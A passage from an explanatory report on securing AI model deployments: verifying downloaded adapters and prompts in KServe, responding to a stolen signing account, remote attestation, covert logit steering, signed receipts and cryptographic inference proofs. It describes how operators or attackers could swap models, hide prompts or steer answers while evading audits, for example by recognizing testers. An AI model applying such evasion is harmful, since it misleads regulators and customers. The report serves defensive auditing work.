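| 140 GB | 37 minutes | Under 0.1% longer | 53% longer |

The separate pass added about 20 minutes for the larger file because the machine had only 32 GB of memory and had to read the whole file from disk again. It added 13 seconds for the 14 GB file, so the shop would hardly notice the difference with its 4 GB copy.

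These tests used one machine with a fairly slow disk, so the exact times will differ elsewhere. They also measured only the digests. Verifying a signature adds some time that does not depend on the size of the model, and nobody has measured it on KServe.

### What KServe has adopted

Georgii Kliukovkin wrote the study, the new delivery code and the proposal for checking downloads, so the paper is partly an argument for its author's own designs. Kliukovkin published the raw data and the test program so others can repeat the measurements.

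By July 2026, KServe had accepted only one of the three pieces of work, the method that attaches a container image as a read-only folder. The code that lets the storage initializer download container images was still under review, and the digest and signature checks were a proposal to the KServe community. KServe does not appear to have announced adopting either since then. An operator who wants KServe's downloads verified today probably has to add the check.

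KServe's storage initializer can already decrypt an encrypted model inside protected hardware before passing it to the server. The proposed checks would run at the same stage, which may make them easier for the project to accept.

### The gap between checking and using

A file can change after a program checks it and before another program uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

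Suppose an admission tool looks up the contractor's main branch, finds the approved commit aaaaaa and lets the server start. Before the download begins, an attacker moves the branch to bbbbbb, so the server loads an adapter the tool did not approve. Pinning the download to the approved commit prevents this, and so does checking the bytes as they arrive.

Kliukovkin's design also leaves files open to tampering after they are downloaded and verified. They sit in a folder that other programs in the same group of containers can share, so a malicious program there could change them, as could an administrator with access to the running containers. The model server has read-only access to the folder, which protects only against changes made through the server itself. Kliukovkin assumes that the other programs are trustworthy and leaves repeated checking for future work.

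If the model server crashes and restarts in the same pod, Kubernetes does not run the storage initializer again, so the server reloads the old files without a new check. A startup check would also miss an adapter that someone loads into a running server, as vLLM allows. The shop should restrict runtime loading to its deployment system or turn it off.

### Why a warning is not enough

Companies often introduce a new check in a mode that only warns. The server starts even if verification fails, and the failure appears in a log or on a dashboard. This shows how many existing models would fail, but it provides no protection, because customers are already talking to the altered model by the time someone reads the warning. Kliukovkin's proposal allows this mode only as a temporary step for companies with many unsigned models.

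In the proposal's stricter mode, the server doesn't start unless verification succeeds. A missing signature, a crashed verifier or an unreachable service blocks startup just as a wrong digest does. An attacker who can replace a model in storage can usually also delete the signature beside it, so if the server accepted unsigned models, deleting the signature would be the easiest way to bypass the check.

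In strict mode, an attacker who controls the storage can stop new servers from starting by damaging a file. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, and so should the shop, because it could answer customers by email for a day. A hospital that depends on its assistant might reasonably keep a verified spare copy somewhere the attacker can't reach.

The proposal also lets each team have its own policy, but only administrators of the whole system can set it. Otherwise, a careless team could switch its policy to warnings only without anyone noticing.

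### Tools that already exist

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how its model validation operator checks signatures on Kubernetes. An administrator records the locations of the model and its signature, and the identity that should have signed it. The operator adds a small verification step that runs before a marked program starts. If the signature check fails, the program doesn't start.

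The operator acts only on programs that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a program starts without a check if somebody forgets the label. The operator also verifies only models that are already in a mounted folder and does not download them. Sigstore's announcement describes the software as an early version under rapid development.

Other tools can compensate for the missing label. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a talk at DevConf.CZ in June 2026, combined the operator with Kyverno, an admission tool, to block programs that refer to unsigned models.

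Red Hat includes the operator in its signing product. In version 1.4, Red Hat lists the admission tool for container images as generally available, but signing and verifying models is still a "Technology Preview," which *Technology previews* does not recommend for production. Red Hat still maintains the operator, and *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026) lists seven versions of OpenShift, the company's edition of Kubernetes, that can run it. For now, a small shop may do better with a short script that verifies the signed folder during the download and refuses to start the server if anything fails. It should test the script with a deliberately altered file, because a broken check can look like a successful one.

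### Finding every affected system

A module that passed the gate may turn out to be bad months later. Suppose the shop admitted version 4 of the adapter on June 12, with a valid signature from June 10. On June 20, the contractor tells the shop that a thief has controlled the contractor's signing account since June 3.

The shop needs to know which of its systems use version 4. Searching its servers for the adapter's digest, c41d…, will find every separate copy. It will miss a copy that the shop merged into the base model and a quantized version of that merged file, because both have different digests. The shop can find both in its SBOM for AI if the SBOM records parents. It searches for entries with c41d… as a parent, then for entries whose parent is one of those results, and continues until nothing new appears.

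Signed records could make such searches automatic. Google (2025) expects them to automate a significant part of the response to a compromised model. That depends on every step being recorded, because a single unrecorded merge would break the chain of records.

The spread of flagged models is much harder to trace on public sites. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* used data from early 2026 to trace its 16,977 flagged models into other people's work.

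| Where the flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---|
| Public code repositories that refer to them | 5,040 |
| Software packages from projects that refer to them | 185 |
| Models derived from them | 419, with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Hugging Face Spaces (hosted demonstrations and apps) that refer to them | 1,239 |

Most flagged models were not widely used. Only 22% appeared in any public code, and very few were declared as the parent of another model. Some of the code used harmless models that Hugging Face keeps for testing. A few flagged models did spread widely. For example, lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Protect AI had flagged it because its file was in PyTorch's older format and could run code when loaded. Only four of the 24 descendants had moved to safetensors.

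Of the 419 derived models, 43 also carried a flag. The other 376 aren't necessarily safe, since most of the classifier's descendants, for example, had never been scanned. Removing a bad model from a registry wouldn't remove the models derived from it. Each publisher would have to hear about the problem and act on it, and no single list covers them all.

### Refusing a signer whose old signatures still verify

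The thief's signature on version 4 will remain mathematically valid, and its entry in the public log is permanent. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* argues that a verifier can still withdraw trust by refusing the file. CoSAI similarly argues that since the customer decides whom to trust, it can respond to a compromise by changing its own policy, without waiting for a central authority to revoke anything.

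The shop could change its policy in three ways:

| New rule | What it keeps out | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the digest c41d… | Version 4 | Lets in anything else the thief signed |
| Refuse all of the contractor's signatures | Everything the thief signed | Also refuses version 3, which was fine |
| Refuse the contractor's signatures from June 3 onward | Everything the thief signed after that date | Depends on knowing when the theft began |

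The last rule is probably best, with a margin of a few weeks in case the thief got in earlier than the contractor thinks. It works because the log gives the time of each signature. If the contractor had signed with an ordinary key and no log, the thief could put any date on a new file, and the shop would have to distrust every signature it had not already checked and recorded.

Changing the policy does nothing to servers already running, because the gate acts only when a server starts. The shop has to replace each affected server and should use its list to confirm that it has replaced them all.

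### Returning to a known version

The quickest repair is usually to go back to the last good version. The shop should restore the whole signed folder it used before June 12, including the system prompt and the skill. If it restored only the adapter, it might combine version 3 with a prompt the support team wrote for version 4, which nobody would have tested together.

Restoring an old version requires having kept its folder, preferably in the shop's own storage. According to the KServe measurements, a machine that still held the old 140 GB container image could start serving it in about 12 seconds, while one that had to download ordinary files would need about 40 minutes. Keeping the old image takes as much disk space as the model itself.

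An attacker who controls the storage can also replace a module with an older version that has a flaw fixed in the current one. The contractor signed the older version too, so a gate that checks only the signer would admit it. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version, though how to ensure that a signed version is recent enough remains an open question. With a version check, the shop must deliberately change the expected version before it can return to an older one, and it should require two people to approve that change, as it does for the system prompt.

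### Watching the log for unexpected signatures

In this example, the thief had access for 17 days before the contractor warned anyone. Somebody watching the public log could have noticed the unexpected signature on version 4 on June 10.

Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes a program that scans a transparency log and checks that nobody has rewritten it. Publishers can run it on their own computers or as a scheduled job on GitHub. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) reports on work to make the program ready for production use. The program notifies publishers of new signatures connected with their packages.

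Sigstore's *Threat Model* makes users responsible for monitoring and advises a second login factor on every account that signs. The contractor is best placed to monitor its own signing identity because it knows which signatures it made. The shop could monitor that identity too, but it would see signatures for other clients and couldn't tell which were genuine. It would be better for the contract to require the contractor to monitor the identity and to set a deadline for reporting anything unexpected.

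An alert works best when the signature comes at an unusual time or from an unusual place. In the TanStack attack, the signatures looked like those on ordinary releases, so a maintainer would have had to notice that nobody had planned a release that day.

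## Showing outsiders which modules are running

The shop's gate and signed folder give the shop good evidence about its own server, but customers see only a chat window, as does a consumer agency looking into complaints about the assistant. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that people who query a hosted model cannot check which model answered. A routing service may have swapped in a cheaper model, or an attacker may have altered the answer on its way, and either could have happened even if the answer is good. The agency could ask the shop for its list of modules, but it would have to trust the shop that the list matches the server. Remote attestation replaces some of that trust with evidence from the server's processor.

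### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on the same kind of protected hardware as attested training. For the shop's assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The shop publishes the source code of its serving program and the digest of the finished program. Anyone can build the program from the source and get the same digest.
2. When the server starts, the processor loads the program into its protected memory and computes a digest of what it loaded, called the measurement.
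3. The agency's computer sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the server's encryption key. The chip's manufacturer certifies the key that makes this signature.
5. The agency's computer checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the published digest.
6. If everything matches, the agency encrypts its questions with the key from the report and sends them.

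The nonce stops the shop from reusing a report it saved before changing the program. The encryption key stops it from passing on a report from another, honest machine, because only the machine that made the report can read the questions.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation identifies the running code but does not show that it is harmless. A matching measurement is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source and can rebuild the same program from it.

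The measurement normally covers the program but not the 4-bit copy, the adapter or the system prompt, which the program reads later. The program therefore has to compute their digests and put them in the signed report, which the hardware allows. A report does not cover modules loaded after it was issued, so the program must either refuse new modules while it runs or issue a new report each time it loads one.

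*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) proposes a way to keep such reports current. It uses a Merkle tree to combine separate digests for the hardware, software libraries and model into one, so a change to one part requires recomputing only the digests above it. The paper sets out the mathematics but does not test the method on a running service.

### Steering without changing the weights

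An operator can steer a model's answers as it generates them, without changing the weights, the adapter or the prompt. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows why an outsider can't identify this steering from the answers alone.

A model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token w a raw score z(w), and these scores determine the probability P(w) of choosing it. The operator can adjust the scores before the choice:

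z′(w) = z(w) + λ s(w)

The new probability of w is proportional to P(w) × exp(λ s(w)), where s(w) is the adjustment that the operator's rule gives to w and λ is the rule's strength.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's model which of two kettles to buy, and the model would recommend kettle A 40% of the time and kettle B 60%. The shop earns more on A, so it adds 0.405 to A's score and subtracts 0.405 from B's. Since exp(0.405) is about 1.5, A's probability rises to 0.4 × 1.5 = 60% and B's falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 40%.

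Camargo's proof generalizes this. Let Q(w) be any probabilities the operator wants, provided they are zero for tokens the model could never write. If the operator sets λ s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w)), the result is P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w). A different model could have learned Q in training and use no steering. Both systems would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so no number of questions could distinguish them.

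Camargo acknowledges that the proof is simple. If the laboratory's model is open, an agency can run it and compare its answers with the shop's. A difference would show that the shop had added something, but not whether it was an adapter, a system prompt or a steering rule. A steering rule's strength can also depend on who is asking, so the agency might see no steering on its test account while other customers' answers are steered. Camargo finds that a major provider could secretly steer answers for political or commercial ends, but does not find that any does.

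### What a full statement has to cover

Attesting the base model's weights would therefore tell the agency little about the kettles. Camargo suggests a signed statement that covers more:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H stands for a digest, θ for the model's weights, I for the steering policy, S for the sampling settings (the rules for choosing among likely tokens), C for the serving code and t for the time. Sign_K means signing all of it with the key K. Camargo also describes a deployment manifest, which adds the system prompt and the source of any documents the model retrieves but leaves out the serving code and the time. Neither list is enough for the shop's assistant.

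| Part of the running system | In the signed statement R | In the manifest | What the shop could change unseen if nobody listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, at the precision that runs | Yes | Yes | Swap in a cheaper model |
| Adapter and its strength | Not named | Not named | Load an unapproved version |
| Chat template | Not named | Not named | Add hidden text to conversations |
| System prompt | No | Yes | Tell the assistant never to mention refunds |
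| Agent skill and retrieved documents | No | Documents only | Send customers to paid links |
| Sampling settings | Yes | Yes | Make answers more random |
| Steering policy | Yes | Yes | Favor kettle A |
| Serving code | Yes | No | Ignore any of the listed modules |
| Time | Yes | No | Show an old statement |

The shop already signs its 4-bit copy, adapter, prompt and skill as one folder, so it could put that folder's digest in the hardware's report and add the remaining rows. A merged adapter doesn't need its own row because it is part of the weights.

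*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a longer list for commercial services, including the rules for splitting text into tokens and ending an answer. It also covers ways to save money that a list of files would miss, such as dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting the model's reasoning short or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

### Services that offer attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known precedent. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and the phone sends a request only to a server that attests that it is running software on a public list. The phone does the checking, so customers don't need to know that attestation exists. They still depend heavily on Apple, which makes both the phone and the servers. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Google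 and Meta also run private AI clouds in production.

Businesses that buy access to a model have had fewer options. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines, and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips supported confidential computing, but none of the four companies offered attested answers through its ordinary model service. Ansari rated attested inference "near-term" (two to three years away) and attributed its absence more to product decisions than to missing technology. Certificates tying each answer to the exact input and weights were further off and still needed research.

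On November 25, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) describes it as an alpha product with no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI is building up capacity but has given no date for general release. Cohere had announced confidential computing for its Model Vault service in September, and *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the whole serving stack for auditors. Anthropic's enterprise controls, announced the same month, keep data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, which is useful for privacy but doesn't identify the model.

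The main promise of these products is that the provider can't read customers' data. Neither account of OpenAI's pilot mentions a way for customers to verify the model's adapters or hidden instructions. The same hardware could support that, but OpenAI would have to include digests of the adapters and instructions in its reports.

### Flaws in the hardware and the attested code

To rely on attestation, the agency must trust the chip's manufacturer, as Song objects, along with the chip's internal software and its resistance to leaks. Attestation also ties a service to certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The agency still needs much less trust than if it relied on everyone who can log in to the shop's server, since a chip maker has little reason to help a shop hide an adapter.

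A better objection is that, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection NVIDIA declares for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That may be tolerable if the threat is a dishonest employee or a hacker, but the agency is worried about the shop itself, which might keep the machine on its own premises. Renting the machine from a cloud company helps, because the shop would then need that company's cooperation to tamper with the hardware. It would not help against a government that controls the data center, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against such an operator.

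So far, ordinary software mistakes have caused more visible trouble. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two cases from November. In the first, a researcher's test revealed a breach or misuse of customers' prompts at Phala, a company that runs only attested inference. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected Phala. The breached server had been left in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, another such provider, the attestation worked as designed, but the software it identified inside the protected area had flaws that let an attacker run malicious code.

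Outside reviewers had flagged part of NEAR AI's weakness in August but missed the steps the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these smaller providers share. Miller also says that four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in another provider's encryption. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for such problems, but few of them are looking.

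### Signed receipts

A service can provide evidence with less work by signing its answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the service return a signed receipt that ties a digest of the customer's request to a digest of the answer. The customer supplies a nonce and can require a receipt, in which case the service must report an error if it can't provide one.

Many services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Guan's receipt combines each piece's digest with a running digest of everything before it, so the check fails if anyone drops, reorders or adds a piece. A reseller that legitimately rewrites requests can sign a record of the change.

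Suppose a customer says the assistant promised a refund and the shop denies it. A receipt would settle the argument and expose a middleman that had altered the answer, but it would not show which adapter produced the promise. Guan states that a receipt proves neither which weights were used nor that there was no hidden prompt. Song objects more bluntly that a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

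Receipts are more informative when the signing key exists only inside attested hardware, because the key then links each answer to the measured program. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises this combination and has the customer's own software check the hardware report before it sends anything. Because of the November breach, customers should make sure this check is switched on and rejects servers in developer mode.

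### Testing whether the service has changed

An agency can also test a service without its cooperation by comparing its answers with a reference model's. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of 17 unofficial services that claimed to provide well-known models and had been used in 187 research papers. In the identity tests, 45.83% of endpoints failed, and performance differed from the official service by up to 47.21%. Some endpoints that seemed to have the right model still behaved differently.

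Statistical tests work best when the change is large and affects everyone. Suppose the approved assistant wrongly approves 2% of refund requests and a cheaper substitute approves 14%. If the shop switched completely, 1,000 test requests would produce about 140 wrong approvals instead of 20. If the shop sent only 5% of conversations to the substitute, the agency would expect about 26, and two runs of an unchanged assistant could easily differ by six. The agency would need about 10,000 requests before the change and 10,000 after it to have a good chance of noticing. By then the shop might have recognized the tester and given it the approved assistant.

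Someone who has the weights can do much better. In *TOPLOC*, the service supplies compact digests of the numbers passing through the model, and a verifier compares them with its own calculation. In its experiments, this method caught every change to the model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Song points out that such methods need the weights and the full prompt, which customers of a closed model never have. They would suit an auditor who received both from the service in confidence.

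### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With cryptographic proofs, outsiders don't have to rely on the chip maker, and the provider doesn't have to share the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed digest that reveals nothing about the model, and then proves that the committed model produced each answer. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for a shop's chat window.

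Song cuts the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.1, ten checks catch the cheating 65% of the time. Song requires 2,073 checks at that setting, largely because a dishonest provider could produce many proofs in private and publish only one that passes. Even with this shortcut, a proof for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about a hundredth of a second.

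The default setting, σ = 0.5, is looser and needs 315 checks. It would let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song chose it to catch wholesale substitution, such as the use of a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes made to the words after the full computation. The kettle rule may change only one word in an answer, so it would probably go undetected. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lighter method, which adds 0.97% to the provider's time for LLaMA 2 and is up to 48% more robust to tailored attacks than the best earlier method.

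| Evidence | What the outsider needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Published digests and source code | A change to any listed module | Flaws in listed modules, physical attacks |
| Signed receipt | The service's public key | An altered or denied answer | The weights, hidden prompts, a dishonest service |
| Statistical test | Many questions and a reference | Large changes that affect most users | Rare changes, and which module caused them |
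| Sampled cryptographic proof | The published commitment | Large departures from the committed model | Small changes to the wording |

### Secret prompts and disclosed steering

Companies that regard their system prompts as trade secrets can publish digests of them and show the text only to an auditor. A plain digest would let a competitor confirm a guess at a short prompt, so the company should mix in a secret random number before computing it. Companies that publish their prompts could use a plain digest, which anyone could check against the published text. That would have helped in July 2025, when xAI blamed a line in Grok's system prompt that was missing from the published history.

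A digest of a steering policy shows only whether the policy has changed. Camargo therefore wants signed logs of every change and independent auditors who compare the policy with what the company has declared. The agency can also test for favoritism directly by asking the assistant to compare kettle A with kettle B, then B with A, many times and in different words. If the assistant keeps preferring A and the facts don't justify it, the agency has good reason to demand the policy.

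The law on undisclosed steering is unsettled. Camargo does not think it automatically breaks the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, because the ban depends on purpose and harm. Advertising rules seem a closer fit, since the US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements already calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship may affect how people interpret a recommendation. Following that guidance, the shop would tell customers in the chat window that it earns more on kettle A. Customers could understand this without checking a signature.
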